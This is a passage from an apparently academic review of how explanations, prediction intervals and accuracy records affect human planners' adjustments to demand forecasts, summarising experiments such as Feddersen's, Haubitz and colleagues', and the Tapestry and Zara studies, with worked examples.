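A contribution from "unemployment rate" may mean little to a planner without context. In *Semantic XAI for contextualized demand forecasting explanations*, Rožanec and Mladenić (2021) describe a system they built to provide this context for a manufacturer. It finds the most important inputs for a forecast, translates them into broader concepts and searches for related news. The system also suggests datasets that might improve the model.

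The system hides the model's exact inputs because they may be commercially sensitive. A planner might see "economic context" rather than unemployment or economic output. If she learns that unemployment has risen, she can't tell whether the forecast already reflects it.

Rožanec and colleagues later compared two ways of finding this material, using explanations for 56 products of a supplier to the car industry. They counted an entry as precise if it was related to the model's inputs. About 95–97% of the news stories were precise. For entries from Google's Knowledge Graph, a large database of people, places and organisations, the figure was 76% for the top results and only 46% for the top three. In one error, an automatic step linked the Purchasing Managers' Index, a measure of business activity, to managers in Gaelic games.

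Precision in this sense does not mean that the model used the news or that the news affected demand. A planner who reads about a strike at a car factory next to her forecast might assume that the forecast accounts for it, so the display should mark each story as a model input or as background.

### Written explanations

A language model can turn a breakdown into a few sentences or answer a planner's questions about it. This job is more limited than that of the agents that revise forecasts, but it has its own risk because the text can be plausible but wrong.

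For the Memorial Day forecast, a language model might write that sales will be close to normal because the holiday has little effect on this product. That fits a forecast of 70 and a level of 72, but it contradicts the calculation, in which the holiday adds 43.1. A planner who knows that the holiday matters would add her 40 units and count its effect twice. The language model is especially likely to produce a wrong explanation like this if it is given only the forecast and the sales history, because its reasons are then guesses.

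Software can prevent some of these errors by giving the language model the full breakdown and then checking every number and direction in the text against it. The company can also test whether the text depends on the breakdown by changing the holiday's effect from +43.1 to −43.1 in a test copy and asking for a new explanation. If the new text still describes the holiday as raising sales, the language model is drawing on general knowledge about holidays.

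A short text summary needs a link to the full breakdown, just as a short list of inputs needs a link to what it leaves out. Even a summary that describes the breakdown accurately repeats its faults, such as credit split arbitrarily between a promotion and a discount.

### What planners ask for

In *Towards Trustworthy AI in Demand Planning*, Zhu, Christensen and colleagues (2025), from the Technical University of Denmark and Microsoft, used unstructured interviews to ask demand planners what they wanted from an explanation. They then sorted the points that came up into groups. They do not report how many planners they interviewed, so it is unclear how widely other planners want the same things.

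They identified seven needs:

- to make better decisions
- to trust the predictions
- to understand why the model made a prediction
- to understand what happens to demand when an input changes
- to increase demand using the available inputs
- to test hypotheses
- to control the forecasting model.

Zhu and colleagues worked with planners to prioritize the third, fourth and fifth questions. An additive breakdown or Shapley values can help answer the third. The fourth and fifth are about causes, and none of the methods in this section can answer them from ordinary sales data alone. A planner who receives a chart of contributions may well use it to answer them anyway.

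The seven needs don't include knowing what information the model lacks, although people in Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiment forecast better once they knew which feature the algorithm used. Planners may not see the value of a list of what the model lacks until they have one, or the subject may not have come up.

Zhu and colleagues did not test whether meeting these needs improves forecasts. Two of their four criteria for a good explanation are that users find it satisfying and that it gives them confidence in their decisions, but an explanation could meet both while planners kept making the same bad overrides. Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an explanation helps. Feddersen's participants were happiest with the version that explained nothing, even though those who saw the parts of the forecast made fewer harmful changes.

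## What people did when shown the model's reasoning

When Feddersen tested his displays of Prophet's forecasts, he knew of no earlier experiment on this kind of transparency in forecasting software. Other researchers had explained a forecasting method to people, compared a readable model with an opaque one at a company, or varied the wording of the reasons attached to a forecast. Their results conflict on whether seeing how a model produced its number makes people more willing to accept it.

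### The parts of a forecast

Feddersen recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. He looked for US workers in management or sales, or students aiming for such jobs, and analysed the results of 230 people. Each participant reviewed Prophet's 14-day forecasts for three food products sold at Walmart and could change any day's figure before approving the forecasts.

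He built three versions of the software. In one, participants saw only past sales and the forecast. In another, they could also select any day and see the parts of its forecast, as in the Memorial Day example. In the third, they could change the parts themselves. If they dragged the Monday effect up, for instance, the forecast rose for every Monday.

| | No explanation | Parts shown | Parts adjustable |
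|---|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts changed | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Adjustment volume | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Error relative to the model's | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Satisfaction | 5.13 | 4.74 | 4.31 |

Adjustment volume is the total size of a person's changes divided by the total size of the changes that would have made the forecast perfect. If the model predicts 1,000 fans and customers buy 1,100, a planner who enters 1,038 has a volume of 0.38. A planner who enters 962 also has a volume of 0.38, because the measure ignores direction.

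People who saw the parts made significantly smaller changes overall than people who saw no explanation. Those who could adjust the parts left the most forecasts unchanged but made larger changes to the rest. Dividing volume by the share of forecasts changed gives them an average of 0.52 per changed forecast, compared with 0.44 for people who saw no explanation and 0.32 for people who could see the parts but not adjust them. They also made four of the five largest adjustments in the experiment, all by redrawing parts. Moving the general level of sales shifts all 14 days at once, which could explain the size of these adjustments.

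All three groups made the forecasts worse on average, by 5% to 8%, and the differences in error between groups were not statistically significant. Errors varied least among people who could see the parts but not change them. The standard deviation of their relative error was 0.22, compared with 0.36 for people who saw no explanation and 0.44 for people who could adjust the parts.

Showing people the parts of the forecast cut the volume of their adjustments by about a third. The error they added also fell by roughly a third, from 7% to 5%. Feddersen concludes that transparency reduced the amount of harmful adjustment, but the figures fit a simpler explanation, that people made the same kinds of change on a smaller scale. The difference in error is too uncertain to support a firm conclusion, but it gives no sign that people became better at choosing what to change.

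The experiment could hardly have shown such an improvement, because participants had no private information and could add only what they saw in the sales chart. Feddersen points out that a person who trusted the model completely and a person who wasn't paying attention would both have made no changes.

Planners can catch some bad forecasts by looking at a chart of past sales, without an explanation of how the forecasts were calculated. Prophet's forecast for one product was visibly too low, and participants improved it considerably. On average, their changes helped only where Prophet was less accurate than simple exponential smoothing.

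Feddersen had planned a harder test, which he tried on ten people. For one product, he raised Monday sales by 30% and lowered Tuesday sales by 20% in the last 16 weeks of its history. He left the forecast unchanged and told participants that the market had recently fluctuated on those two days. Someone who could see Prophet's Monday effect could have compared it with recent Mondays and corrected it. For another product, an imaginary colleague recommended a bad change based on a gut feeling.

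These two tasks would have shown whether people given an explanation correct a real mistake and resist a baseless suggestion. But about half of the ten people found some crucial part of the experiment confusing, and Feddersen removed both tasks because some people felt overwhelmed. The experiment therefore did not test the claim that planners need explanations to catch mistakes in the calculation.

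### Who chose which version

The bonus encouraged people to change forecasts. Participants earned 20 cents for each percentage point by which they reduced a product's error, up to a dollar, and lost nothing if they increased it. Leaving a forecast alone earned no bonus, while a blind guess with an even chance of cutting the error by five points or raising it by five earned 50 cents on average.

This matters more because Feddersen advertised the versions as separate tasks at the same time instead of assigning people to them at random. The task without explanations took less time to learn, so it had the highest median hourly pay, and it filled up much faster than the others. He suspects that experienced workers picked it and realised that the bonus rewarded guessing. Compared with people who had adjustable parts, people in this group did say that the bonus motivated their changes more.

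Participants may also have responded to what the task seemed to ask of them. Those who had no explanation to study had nothing to do except change the forecast. Those who had just worked through a tutorial on seasonal patterns may have felt they had already done enough. Either effect could produce part of the difference in adjustment volume even if the explanation had no influence.

The satisfaction score combined participants' ratings of how well they understood the model, how useful the software would be, whether they could bring in their intuition and how happy they were with their forecasts. Only the gap between the version without an explanation and the adjustable version was clearly larger than chance. People without an explanation rated their understanding at 4.44 on average and people who saw the parts rated theirs at 4.57, contrary to Feddersen's remark that those without an explanation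 thought they understood the most. A tutorial and a full breakdown hardly raised people's sense that they understood the model. Many who received them wrote that they saw the tool's value but wanted more time, experience or explanation.

### The same advice with a simple or a complex explanation

Researchers at the University of Cologne came to the subject after building software that recommended spare-parts stocks for a large equipment manufacturer, whose planners used it in more than 80 national organisations. The company explained the method to its planners because it expected this to make them follow the recommendations more closely. The planners said they liked the transparency, but nobody knew whether it changed what they did.

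Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) first examined this with students in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*. Of the 450 they asked, 94.9% wanted to know how an algorithm advising them worked. They then had 541 students choose which bicycle parts to carry to a repair, within a weight limit. An algorithm ranked the parts by the chance that the repair would need them, divided by their weight. A 2 kg part with a 10% chance scores 5, so it ranks above a 5 kg part with a 20% chance, which scores 4. This method gave the best possible selection in the cases the students saw.

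Students who received no explanation adopted the algorithm's advice in full about 77% of the time, compared with about 69% for students who learned its method. Those who learned the method also rated the algorithm as less competent and less reliable, although it gave both groups the same advice.

In their main experiment, run on Mechanical Turk in May 2020, Haubitz and colleagues asked 509 people to forecast demand. Participants saw ten periods of sales for each of ten products and predicted the next period. They then received an algorithm's forecasts and could revise their own. Demand varied randomly around a constant level, so the best forecast was close to the average of the ten periods.

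Everyone saw the same ten numbers from the algorithm. The researchers told one group only that an algorithm had computed them, and told a second group that the algorithm took the average of the last ten periods. They told the third group that the numbers came from a neural network and provided the calculations needed to reproduce one of its forecasts. Both descriptions were true, because the researchers had trained a network that produced the same forecasts as the average.

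| | No explanation | Average explained | Neural network explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on advice | 49.3% | 36.5% | 55.6% |
| Mean absolute error (units) | 111.2 | 135.0 | 106.8 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |

Suppose demand averages 1,000 units over the ten periods, but the last few were high and a participant first guesses 1,300. With these average weights, her final forecast would be 1,152 without an explanation, 1,191 after learning that the advice is an average, and 1,133 after reading about the neural network. The algorithm's error, measured against the true level of demand, was 66.2 units, so all three groups would have been more accurate if they had copied its forecasts.

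People who learned about the average rated their understanding of the method highest but forecast worst. Their error was 21% higher than that of people who knew nothing about the algorithm. This suggests that a planner who understands a forecast will not necessarily override it well. Self-ratings are weaker evidence of understanding than a test, but few people misunderstand an average.

A defender of explanations could reply that these people understood the calculation but not why it suited the data. The explanation described how to take an average, but it didn't tell them that demand had no trend, which made the average hard to beat. Someone who mistook noise for rising sales had a sensible reason to distrust the average. A company could test this by adding a sentence to the explanation such as "sales of this product have shown no lasting trend, and the average has predicted them better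 than recent sales".

### When a method looks too simple

Haubitz and colleagues had expected people to be disappointed by the explanation that the algorithm averages ten numbers. They cite an earlier survey of 226 people, in which 42% described an algorithm as a set of equations and only 14% as a single formula or piece of logic. Someone who imagines a sophisticated system may conclude that its advice is worth little after learning that it only takes an average. Participants did rate the expected value of the advice lower with the explanation, at 4.90 out of 7, than without one, at 5.57.

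The researchers also asked both groups that had received an explanation to rate whether the method was too simple or too complex for the task, on a scale where 4 meant appropriate and lower ratings meant too simple. Below 4, each one-point drop in the rating went with a drop of about 15 percentage points in the weight on advice. Ratings above 4 made no significant difference. After the researchers accounted for these ratings, which of the two methods a participant had read about no longer mattered.

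In *The risk of algorithm transparency*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) report a set of experiments in which people used the advice more as the method seemed more complex, until it seemed complex enough and use levelled off. They call this pattern a "plateau curve" and conclude that what matters is how well the algorithm seems to fit the task, rather than the algorithm itself.

In the 2020 experiment, however, participants rated the complexity only after entering their final forecasts. Some who had ignored the advice may have called the method too simple as a way to justify their choice. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, so the effect of the explanation on the weight participants gave the advice is secure, but the psychological reason for that effect is less certain.

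The neural network's effect is harder to explain. Reading about the network raised the weight people gave the advice by about six percentage points, but they did not rate the advice as more valuable than people who read nothing did, and their error was not clearly lower. They may have felt less able to argue with a method they only half understood. The calculations gave them no reason to trust one of the ten forecasts more than another, so if the description helped at all, it did so by making people more willing to follow the advice.

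More than half of the people who reached the comprehension questions failed them and could not take part, so the participants probably read their instructions more carefully than the average online worker. Like Feddersen's participants, they had no information that the model lacked. Haubitz and colleagues leave the case where the person and the algorithm have different information to later research, and note that simply following an algorithm would not be enough there.

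The plateau curve could explain why Haubitz and colleagues' result differs from Feddersen's, in which people who could see the reasoning changed forecasts less. Prophet's display showed a yearly pattern, a weekly pattern and the effects of named holidays, which few people would consider too simple. Feddersen suggests that the adjustable version made people aware of the model's complexity and intimidated them. The experiments also differ in that Haubitz and colleagues' participants had already committed to their own forecasts, while Feddersen's started from the model's.

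### Overconfident troubleshooting at a fashion company

A study at Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, found the same reluctance to follow a readable method. Tapestry's allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. The study, *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022), compared two models that recommended these quantities.

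Brown describes the comparison in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management. For half of the decisions, allocators received a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received the output of a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays. Both models produced recommendations that conflicted with what the allocators first had in mind.

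Allocators accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations more often than the readable model's. They also did better with the machine-learning model, although DeStefano and colleagues describe the two as performing similarly. In some cases, when allocators overruled the readable model, stores ran out of stock more often and sold less.

DeStefano and colleagues interviewed 14 employees, ten of them decision makers, to find out why. They call the main cause "overconfident troubleshooting". When a recommendation surprises an allocator, she looks at how the model produced it and believes she has found the fault. She then overrules the recommendation because she overestimates her understanding of the process. The interviews showed allocators making up stories that linked the model's inputs to its output.

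In an invented example, a store sold 40 handbags three weeks ago, then 20, then 20 again. The model gives these weeks weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5:

0.2 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 24.

The allocator expects 20. She looks at the inputs, sees sales of 40 in one week and decides that a group of tourists must have come in. She overrides the recommendation and sends 20 bags. If the store normally sells about 25 a week and the 40 was an ordinary good week, she has made a nearly correct recommendation worse.

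The allocator reasoned the same way as the fan planner who subtracted the hotel chain's bulk purchase, but the planner knew about the purchase, while the allocator invented the tourists to explain a number she disliked. A breakdown of the forecast makes both corrections possible. With the machine-learning model, the allocators avoided this mistake because they could not see any single week to remove, but the fan planner could not have made her correction either.

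DeStefano and colleagues found that the allocators also accepted the opaque model partly because they knew that colleagues they respected had helped to develop and test it. The researchers call this effect "social proofing", in which people who are unsure what to do look at what others like them have done and assume that those others know more. According to Brown, the researchers attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of the colleagues' involvement and a model that the allocators couldn't question.

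The comparison therefore changed at least three things at once: how easily allocators could follow the model, what data it used, and whether colleagues endorsed it. Each could explain some of the difference in acceptance. For example, an allocator who knows about a promotion next week has good reason to overrule an average of past sales, but less reason to overrule a model that already includes promotions. She would reject the readable model more often even if she judged every case perfectly.

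The poorer results after rejections suggest that the allocators misjudged some cases. But those results don't measure how much harm readability did, because two models with similar average performance can make errors in different stores and weeks. To isolate the effect of readability, a company would have to use one model for everyone, show its reasoning for half of the decisions, and separately vary whether allocators hear that their colleagues helped build it.

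The finding about colleagues' involvement may be the easiest for a company to apply, and Brown presents it as a lesson for managers. But knowing that a colleague tested the model doesn't help an allocator decide which of its recommendations to reject. If the model has no data on a store's closure for building work, an allocator who trusts her colleagues' judgement could follow its recommendation and send stock to the closed store.

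### The length and tone of written reasons

People also respond to the length and tone of an explanation. In the 2000s, Sinan Gönül, Dilek Önkal and Michael Lawrence gave people interval forecasts, which predict a range such as 900 to 1,100 fans, with explanations that were short or long and expressed weak or strong confidence. People accepted the forecasts more readily when the explanations were long and expressed strong confidence.

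Explanations with more information also persuaded people better than those with less, so tone was not the only influence. But a company that looked only at how many forecasts planners accepted could not tell whether tone or information had persuaded them. Suppose one planner reads that demand will "certainly" stay within the range because the weather, the season and recent sales all point the same way. Another reads that it will "probably" stay within the range because the promotion calendar is empty. The second explanation is shorter and more hesitant, but only that one would prompt a planner who knows about a late promotion to change the forecast.

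Gönül's doctoral thesis (2007), *Yargısal Düzeltmelerde Tahminleri Kullananların Bakış Açısı*, studies adjustments from the forecast user's point of view through a survey of practitioners and three experiments. It examines the form of explanations and what happens when people see both the original forecast and an adjusted one. A manager who receives a planner's override and may override it again is in this position.

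Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence (2008) studied these repeated adjustments in two experiments. According to Feddersen's summary, people preferred human-adjusted forecasts to purely statistical ones, especially when a human explanation came with them. A planner who writes a good explanation of her override may therefore make the next reviewer less likely to change it. That is useful if she knows about a customer's order, but harmful if she has only convinced herself of a story about tourists.

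Surveys of trust don't show whether people respond sensibly. *Antecedents and effects of trust in forecasting advice* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2013) reports two experiments that measured people's stated trust in interval forecasts, the changes they then made, and how those changes affected calibration. An interval forecast is well calibrated if it contains demand as often as it is meant to, such as 90% of the time. Calibration is the result that matters to a company setting its safety stock. If an explanation makes a planner too sure of a range, she can worsen calibration by narrowing it.

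### Acceptance, discrimination and accuracy

An explanation can change how often people accept the model's forecast, how well they can tell which forecasts need changing, and how accurate the final forecasts are. The table groups the main comparisons by these outcomes.

| Comparison | Acceptance | Discrimination | Accuracy or sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feddersen: parts shown or no explanation | Higher with parts shown | Not properly tested | No clear difference |
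| Feddersen: parts adjustable or no explanation | More forecasts left alone, but larger changes to the rest | Not properly tested | No clear difference |
| Haubitz and colleagues: average explained or no explanation | Lower with the explanation | Not tested | Worse with the explanation |
| Haubitz and colleagues: neural network explained or no explanation | Higher with the explanation | Not tested | No clear difference |
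| DeStefano and colleagues: readable or opaque model | Lower with the readable model | Not separated from other differences | Worse with the readable model |

Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence's result on long and confident explanations belongs under acceptance.

Acceptance went up in some comparisons and down in others, so the common expectation that people trust a model more once they can see inside it is too simple. Clear changes in accuracy appeared only where acceptance fell. This doesn't mean that companies should aim for acceptance, because in Haubitz and colleagues' forecasting task the two were bound to move together. If *w* is the weight on advice, then

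final − model = (1 − *w*) × (initial − model).

When the model's forecast is the best available, people can improve their own forecasts only by moving closer to it, and a higher *w* moves them closer.

Giving participants private information would break this link. Suppose Haubitz and colleagues' participants had learned that a customer had ordered an extra 200 units of each of five of the ten products. People who don't know how the advice is calculated might give it a weight of 0.5 on every product. Someone who knows that it is an average of past sales can tell that it leaves out the new orders. She could add 200 units to the advice for those five products and follow it exactly for the rest. Explaining the method might therefore help the most in this case, even though it did the most harm in the actual experiment.

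Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiment on feature transparency came close to this design. Its participants became more discriminating, but they had learned about an input rather than the algorithm's reasoning. The evidence is less encouraging where researchers have explained individual recommendations, as Mishra and colleagues did with used-car prices. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) also deliberately varied the quality of advice in *Advised by an Algorithm*. They had 1,565 people repeat an estimation task to study which information helps a person evaluate an algorithm.

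A hiring experiment gives some evidence that people who understand an algorithm are better at telling when to follow it. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), participants used an algorithm's recommendations and their own private information to decide whether to hire applicants. They also answered questions about how the algorithm produced its recommendations. The 585 who answered every question correctly did no better than the other 376 with an algorithm that simply made predictions. Only the 585 improved further with three more elaborate algorithms, whose recommendations participants had to weigh against their private information.

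If the 585 had merely been better at hiring, they should have done better with the simple algorithm too. But they may have been more patient readers, which would help most with the elaborate algorithms. The researchers did not randomize who understood the rules. To show that understanding itself made the difference, they would have to teach the rules to randomly chosen people until those people could answer the questions, then compare their decisions with everyone else's.

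## Showing the model's past errors and its uncertainty

Software can put a range around each forecast or show how close earlier forecasts came to actual demand, instead of explaining the calculation. Both are possible with any model, and they don't show planners a step in the calculation that they might wrongly blame, as the allocators at Tapestry did.

### Prediction intervals

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the actual value with a stated probability. Suppose the model forecasts demand for 1,000 fans, with an 80% interval of 850 to 1,150. If the interval is right, demand will fall below 850 about one time in ten and exceed 1,150 about as often.

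A simple way to build the interval is to collect the model's past errors on similar products and find the range that leaves out the lowest and highest tenth. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

80% interval = forecast ± 1.28σ.

For the fans, σ is about 117. The 99% interval extends 2.58σ either side of the forecast, from roughly 700 to 1,300. This is twice as wide as the 80% interval, although the forecast is no less certain. The software should therefore always show the percentage and use the same one for every product.

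To check calibration, the company counts how many past intervals contained the actual demand. Out of 200 intervals at 80%, about 160 should contain it, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 5.7. A count of 152 could easily be due to chance, but a count of 130 means the intervals are too narrow. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. A heatwave makes the forecasts for every fan too low at once, so 200 intervals from one week are much weaker evidence than 200 spread over a year.

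If a model makes 200 forecasts with 80% intervals, about 160 of the intervals should contain actual demand, but a model can meet that total and still have either of two faults. If demand exceeded the interval 40 times and never fell below it, the forecasts would be too low. The total would also be right if the intervals contained demand 95% of the time for ordinary weeks and 65% for promotions, with equal numbers of each, but a planner would then trust the promotion forecasts too much. The company should count misses above and below the interval separately for each kind of product and week.

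### What a wide interval justifies

Suppose the interval for the fans is 500 to 1,500 instead. The width only means that the model's error could be large. It gives a planner no reason to think that demand will be above 1,000 rather than below it. Without further information, she should leave the forecast alone, even if it seems vague enough to need adjusting.

If she does have an estimate of her own, the width affects how far she should move. Suppose she expects demand of 1,200, her errors have a standard deviation of 200, and they are independent of the model's. The best weight on the model's forecast is

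200² / (200² + σ²).

With the narrow interval, σ is 117, the model's weight is 0.75, and she should enter about 1,050. With the wide one, σ is 390, the model's weight is 0.21, and she should enter about 1,160. A planner who gives the model the same weight whatever the interval makes the same change in both cases.

The formula doesn't apply when she knows about demand that will come on top of the model's forecast. If a customer has just placed a firm order for 100 extra fans, and the model has no data on it, she should add 100 to the forecast however wide the interval is.

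Uncertainty also affects how much stock to order. If a missed sale costs £8 and an unsold fan costs £5, the retailer should order enough to cover demand with a probability of 8/13, or about 62%. That comes to 1,034 fans with the narrow interval and 1,114 with the wide one. If the inventory system already makes this calculation and a planner also raises the forecast because the interval is wide, the order will include the safety margin twice.

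### An experiment with intervals

*Essays on Trust, Behavior, and Decision-Making in the Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Daschner, 2023) reports an experiment by Daschner and Robert Obermaier on how people use intervals. They asked 221 people online to forecast a new product's weekly demand in two countries. Each person made a forecast, saw an algorithm's, and could then revise their own. In the first country, the algorithm was off by 2%, compared with about 11% for the typical participant. In the second, it was off by 18%, compared with about 7%.

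People who saw only a single number gave it about the same weight in both countries. Showing a 70% interval around the number did not clearly change the weight people gave the good forecast, but it lowered the weight they gave the bad one by 21 percentage points. Labelling its ends "best case" and "worst case", without a percentage, lowered the weight on the bad forecast by about 30 points.

Showing a 99% interval made people ignore the algorithm, whether it was good or bad. The median weight they gave its forecast was about zero in both countries, compared with nearly 0.6 for people who saw a single number. One possible reason is that almost any guess falls inside such a wide range. If a planner first guesses 1,250 fans, her guess is outside the 80% interval of 850 to 1,150 but inside the 99% interval of 700 to 1,300. Seeing the wider interval, she may conclude that the forecast supports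 her guess, even though demand is much more likely to be near 1,000 than near 1,250.

The result for the 70% interval is the best sign so far that a display can lower reliance on bad forecasts without lowering it on good ones. However, it comes from only one good forecast and one bad one, which everybody saw in the same order. Something particular to the second sales chart could have made the interval useful there. Daschner and Obermaier's published version, *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?*, calls intervals only a potential countermeasure.

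### How planners react to errors

Planners see many of the model's errors when the sales figures come in, even without a special display. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, studied how people react to such errors in two laboratory experiments and in about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. People lowered forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low. After poor performance, they adjusted the AI system's forecasts more than a traditional model's, even when the two performed the same. As a system improved, they adjusted its forecasts less.

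McKinley and colleagues attribute the stronger reaction to disappointment, since people expect more from AI. At the retailer, the label and the system changed at the same time, so the laboratory experiments are better evidence that the label matters.

Whether a strong reaction does harm depends on whether the model's errors persist. Suppose the model forecast 100 fans too many last week, and the planner takes a share *k* of that error off this week's forecast. If the errors average zero and the correlation between one week's error and the next is ρ, her mean squared error is the model's multiplied by

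1 + *k*² − 2*k*ρ.

Her correction helps only if the share *k* is less than 2ρ, and it helps most when *k* equals ρ. The table shows how two reactions change the squared error.

| Correlation between successive errors | She corrects half of the last error | She corrects all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +25% | +100% |
| 0.5 | −25% | No change |
| 0.8 | −55% | −60% |

If two systems perform identically, the best correction is the same for both, so a planner who corrects half of the error when the system is called a "statistical model" and all of it when it is called an "AI" must be wrong in at least one case. She could find out which from a report on how often the model errs in the same direction two weeks in a row.

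Comparisons between algorithms and human advisers are less consistent. Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, found that bad advice reduced people's later use of automated forecasts more than their use of human ones. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* reports that people penalized inaccurate algorithms strongly at first, but less over time. In another experiment by Daschner, the use of an algorithm's advice fell about twice as far as the use of a colleague's after the first bad forecast, but the difference could have been chance, and it disappeared after the second. If first impressions matter this much, a company that introduces a new model before it works well may see unnecessary overrides for some time.

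### What a record of past accuracy did

That experiment by Daschner and Obermaier also tested the effect of showing people a model's results after every forecast. The 205 participants forecast demand in nine countries, one after another, with advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or a colleague. Some then saw the percentage errors of their first forecast, their final forecast and the advice. The advice beat the typical participant in seven countries. It was clearly worse in the second country, and in the seventh the researchers had altered it to be off by 50%.

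Participants who had seen earlier results gave these two bad forecasts about 16 percentage points more weight than those who had not. When they learned of the mistake, they gave less weight to the next forecast, which was a good one. Their behaviour was partly reasonable, since nobody could have known in the second country that a good adviser was about to be wrong. It is harder to excuse in the seventh, where they had some chance of spotting the 50% error from the sales chart. Daschner suggests that a summary of many past forecasts would put less emphasis on the latest one, but he did not test this.

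*The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use advice from algorithms, human experts or systems that combine the two. Explicit accuracy information increased the use of all three kinds of source, and people used more accurate sources more. Accuracy is a sensible basis for choosing between advisers, but a planner usually has one model, and its average accuracy is the same for every forecast. That figure can correct a general belief that the model is better or worse than it is, but it gives her no reason to treat one product differently from another.

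*The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) compared a performance display with explanations. The experiment concerned ordering, not forecasting. Participants ran an imaginary bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order. For 30 rounds, an AI recommended a quantity, and they could accept it or keep their own. The table covers the five groups that had the AI's help.

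| What participants saw | Recommendations followed | Trust in AI afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| General information only | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Why the AI was designed as it was | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| How it calculated the order, step by step | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Both explanations | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| The AI's total earnings beside their own | 48.2% | 4.84 |

The earnings display clearly raised trust, but it did not clearly increase use of the recommendations compared with giving only general information. Participants would have earned about 10% more on average by always following the AI. The comparison is also weakened because Altintas and colleagues recruited the earnings group four months after the others.

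Altintas and colleagues also varied how unpredictable demand was. Participants followed the AI more often when demand ranged from 50 to 950 loaves a day than when it ranged from 450 to 550, but they trusted the AI less and followed it less as the rounds went on. Altintas and colleagues suspect that participants judged each recommendation by how close it came to that day's demand. An order that earns the most over a month can still miss one day's demand by hundreds of loaves. Showing planners the daily misses of a system designed to maximise profit encourages the same mistake.

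The most favourable results come from two field experiments, also on ordering. Lu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans’ Inventory Ordering Behaviors?*, told managers how well the algorithm advising them performed. Both positive and negative information improved the managers' orders, but negative information helped more. The gains were larger for products with low sales and uncertain demand, and for managers who had been performing poorly.

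Bad news about the algorithm's performance also helped managers, which suggests that performance information does more than make people follow the algorithm, unless the managers had been following it too closely before. Lu and colleagues identify two mechanisms, greater compliance with the algorithm and more deliberation. A manager who deliberates more may get better at picking out the recommendations that need changing. She may also just take more care over every order, which would improve her results without making her better at telling good recommendations from bad.

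### Revenue figures at Zara

A performance display can also show people their own results instead of the algorithm's. The fashion retailer Zara did this with software that recommended price cuts to maximise revenue from its end-of-season sales. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised sale revenue by 5.8%. But *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that in the winter 2010 sales, managers in countries where Zara owned the shops accepted only 61% of its recommendations, and franchise managers only 46%.

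Managers kept their earlier habit of cutting a price when the stock looked unlikely to sell out before the sales ended. The longer a product's stock would last at the current rate of sales, the more likely they were to overrule the software, usually with a deeper cut. Yet it can be more profitable to leave some stock unsold than to cut the price of all of it.

In 2011, Zara added a revenue measure to the screen, which divided sale revenue so far by the value of the initial stock at full price. It had no significant effect on how often managers accepted the recommendations. A figure of 43, for example, means little to a manager without a comparison. In 2012, Zara added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year beside this measure, so she could see that she had reached 47 by then. Acceptance among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to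 managers of Zara's own shops.

Zara made both changes for everyone at once, so the comparison group saw them too. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call their results on the two changes preliminary and say the results may underestimate the effect. Acceptance rose most, by 15 points, among the franchise managers who had accepted the fewest recommendations, and fell by 5 points among those who had accepted the most. Some of that pattern could appear without any new display, because managers with unusually low or high acceptance in one period tend to move back towards the average in the next.

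The new figures reminded managers that their goal was revenue, which could correct a habit of cutting prices too far, but the figures did not show which recommendations were wrong. A demand planner who inflates forecasts because she worries about empty shelves might benefit from a similar reminder, such as last year's cost of unsold stock next to this year's.

### A separate record for each kind of product

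A record of the model's average performance is more useful when the company splits it by the kinds of case the model forecasts well and badly. Suppose a planner forecasts demand for kettles and garden furniture, and the company has logged the model's forecasts and her own first forecasts for both.

| Product group | Forecasts | Model's mean error | Planner's mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettles | 80 | 20 | 35 |
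| Garden furniture | 20 | 90 | 50 |
| All products | 100 | 34 | 38 |

If she sees only the bottom row, she learns that the model is slightly more accurate than she is. She might then follow it every time, which would give a mean error of 34. If she sees the two groups separately, she can follow the model on kettles and use her own forecasts for garden furniture, which lowers the mean error to 26.

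Splitting the record by event can narrow the task further. Suppose five of the 20 furniture forecasts were for weeks with a bank holiday, and the model's mean error was 210 in those weeks and 50 in the other fifteen. If the planner's mean error was 50 in both kinds of week, replacing the model's forecasts in ordinary weeks would not reduce the mean error. She could review only the five bank holiday forecasts and still reach a mean error of 50 across all 20.

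The record should show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. If they were about 200 units too low in every bank-holiday week, the company can correct them automatically or add bank holidays to the model's inputs. The company must then tell the planner and start a new record, or she will keep adding 200 units to forecasts that already include them.

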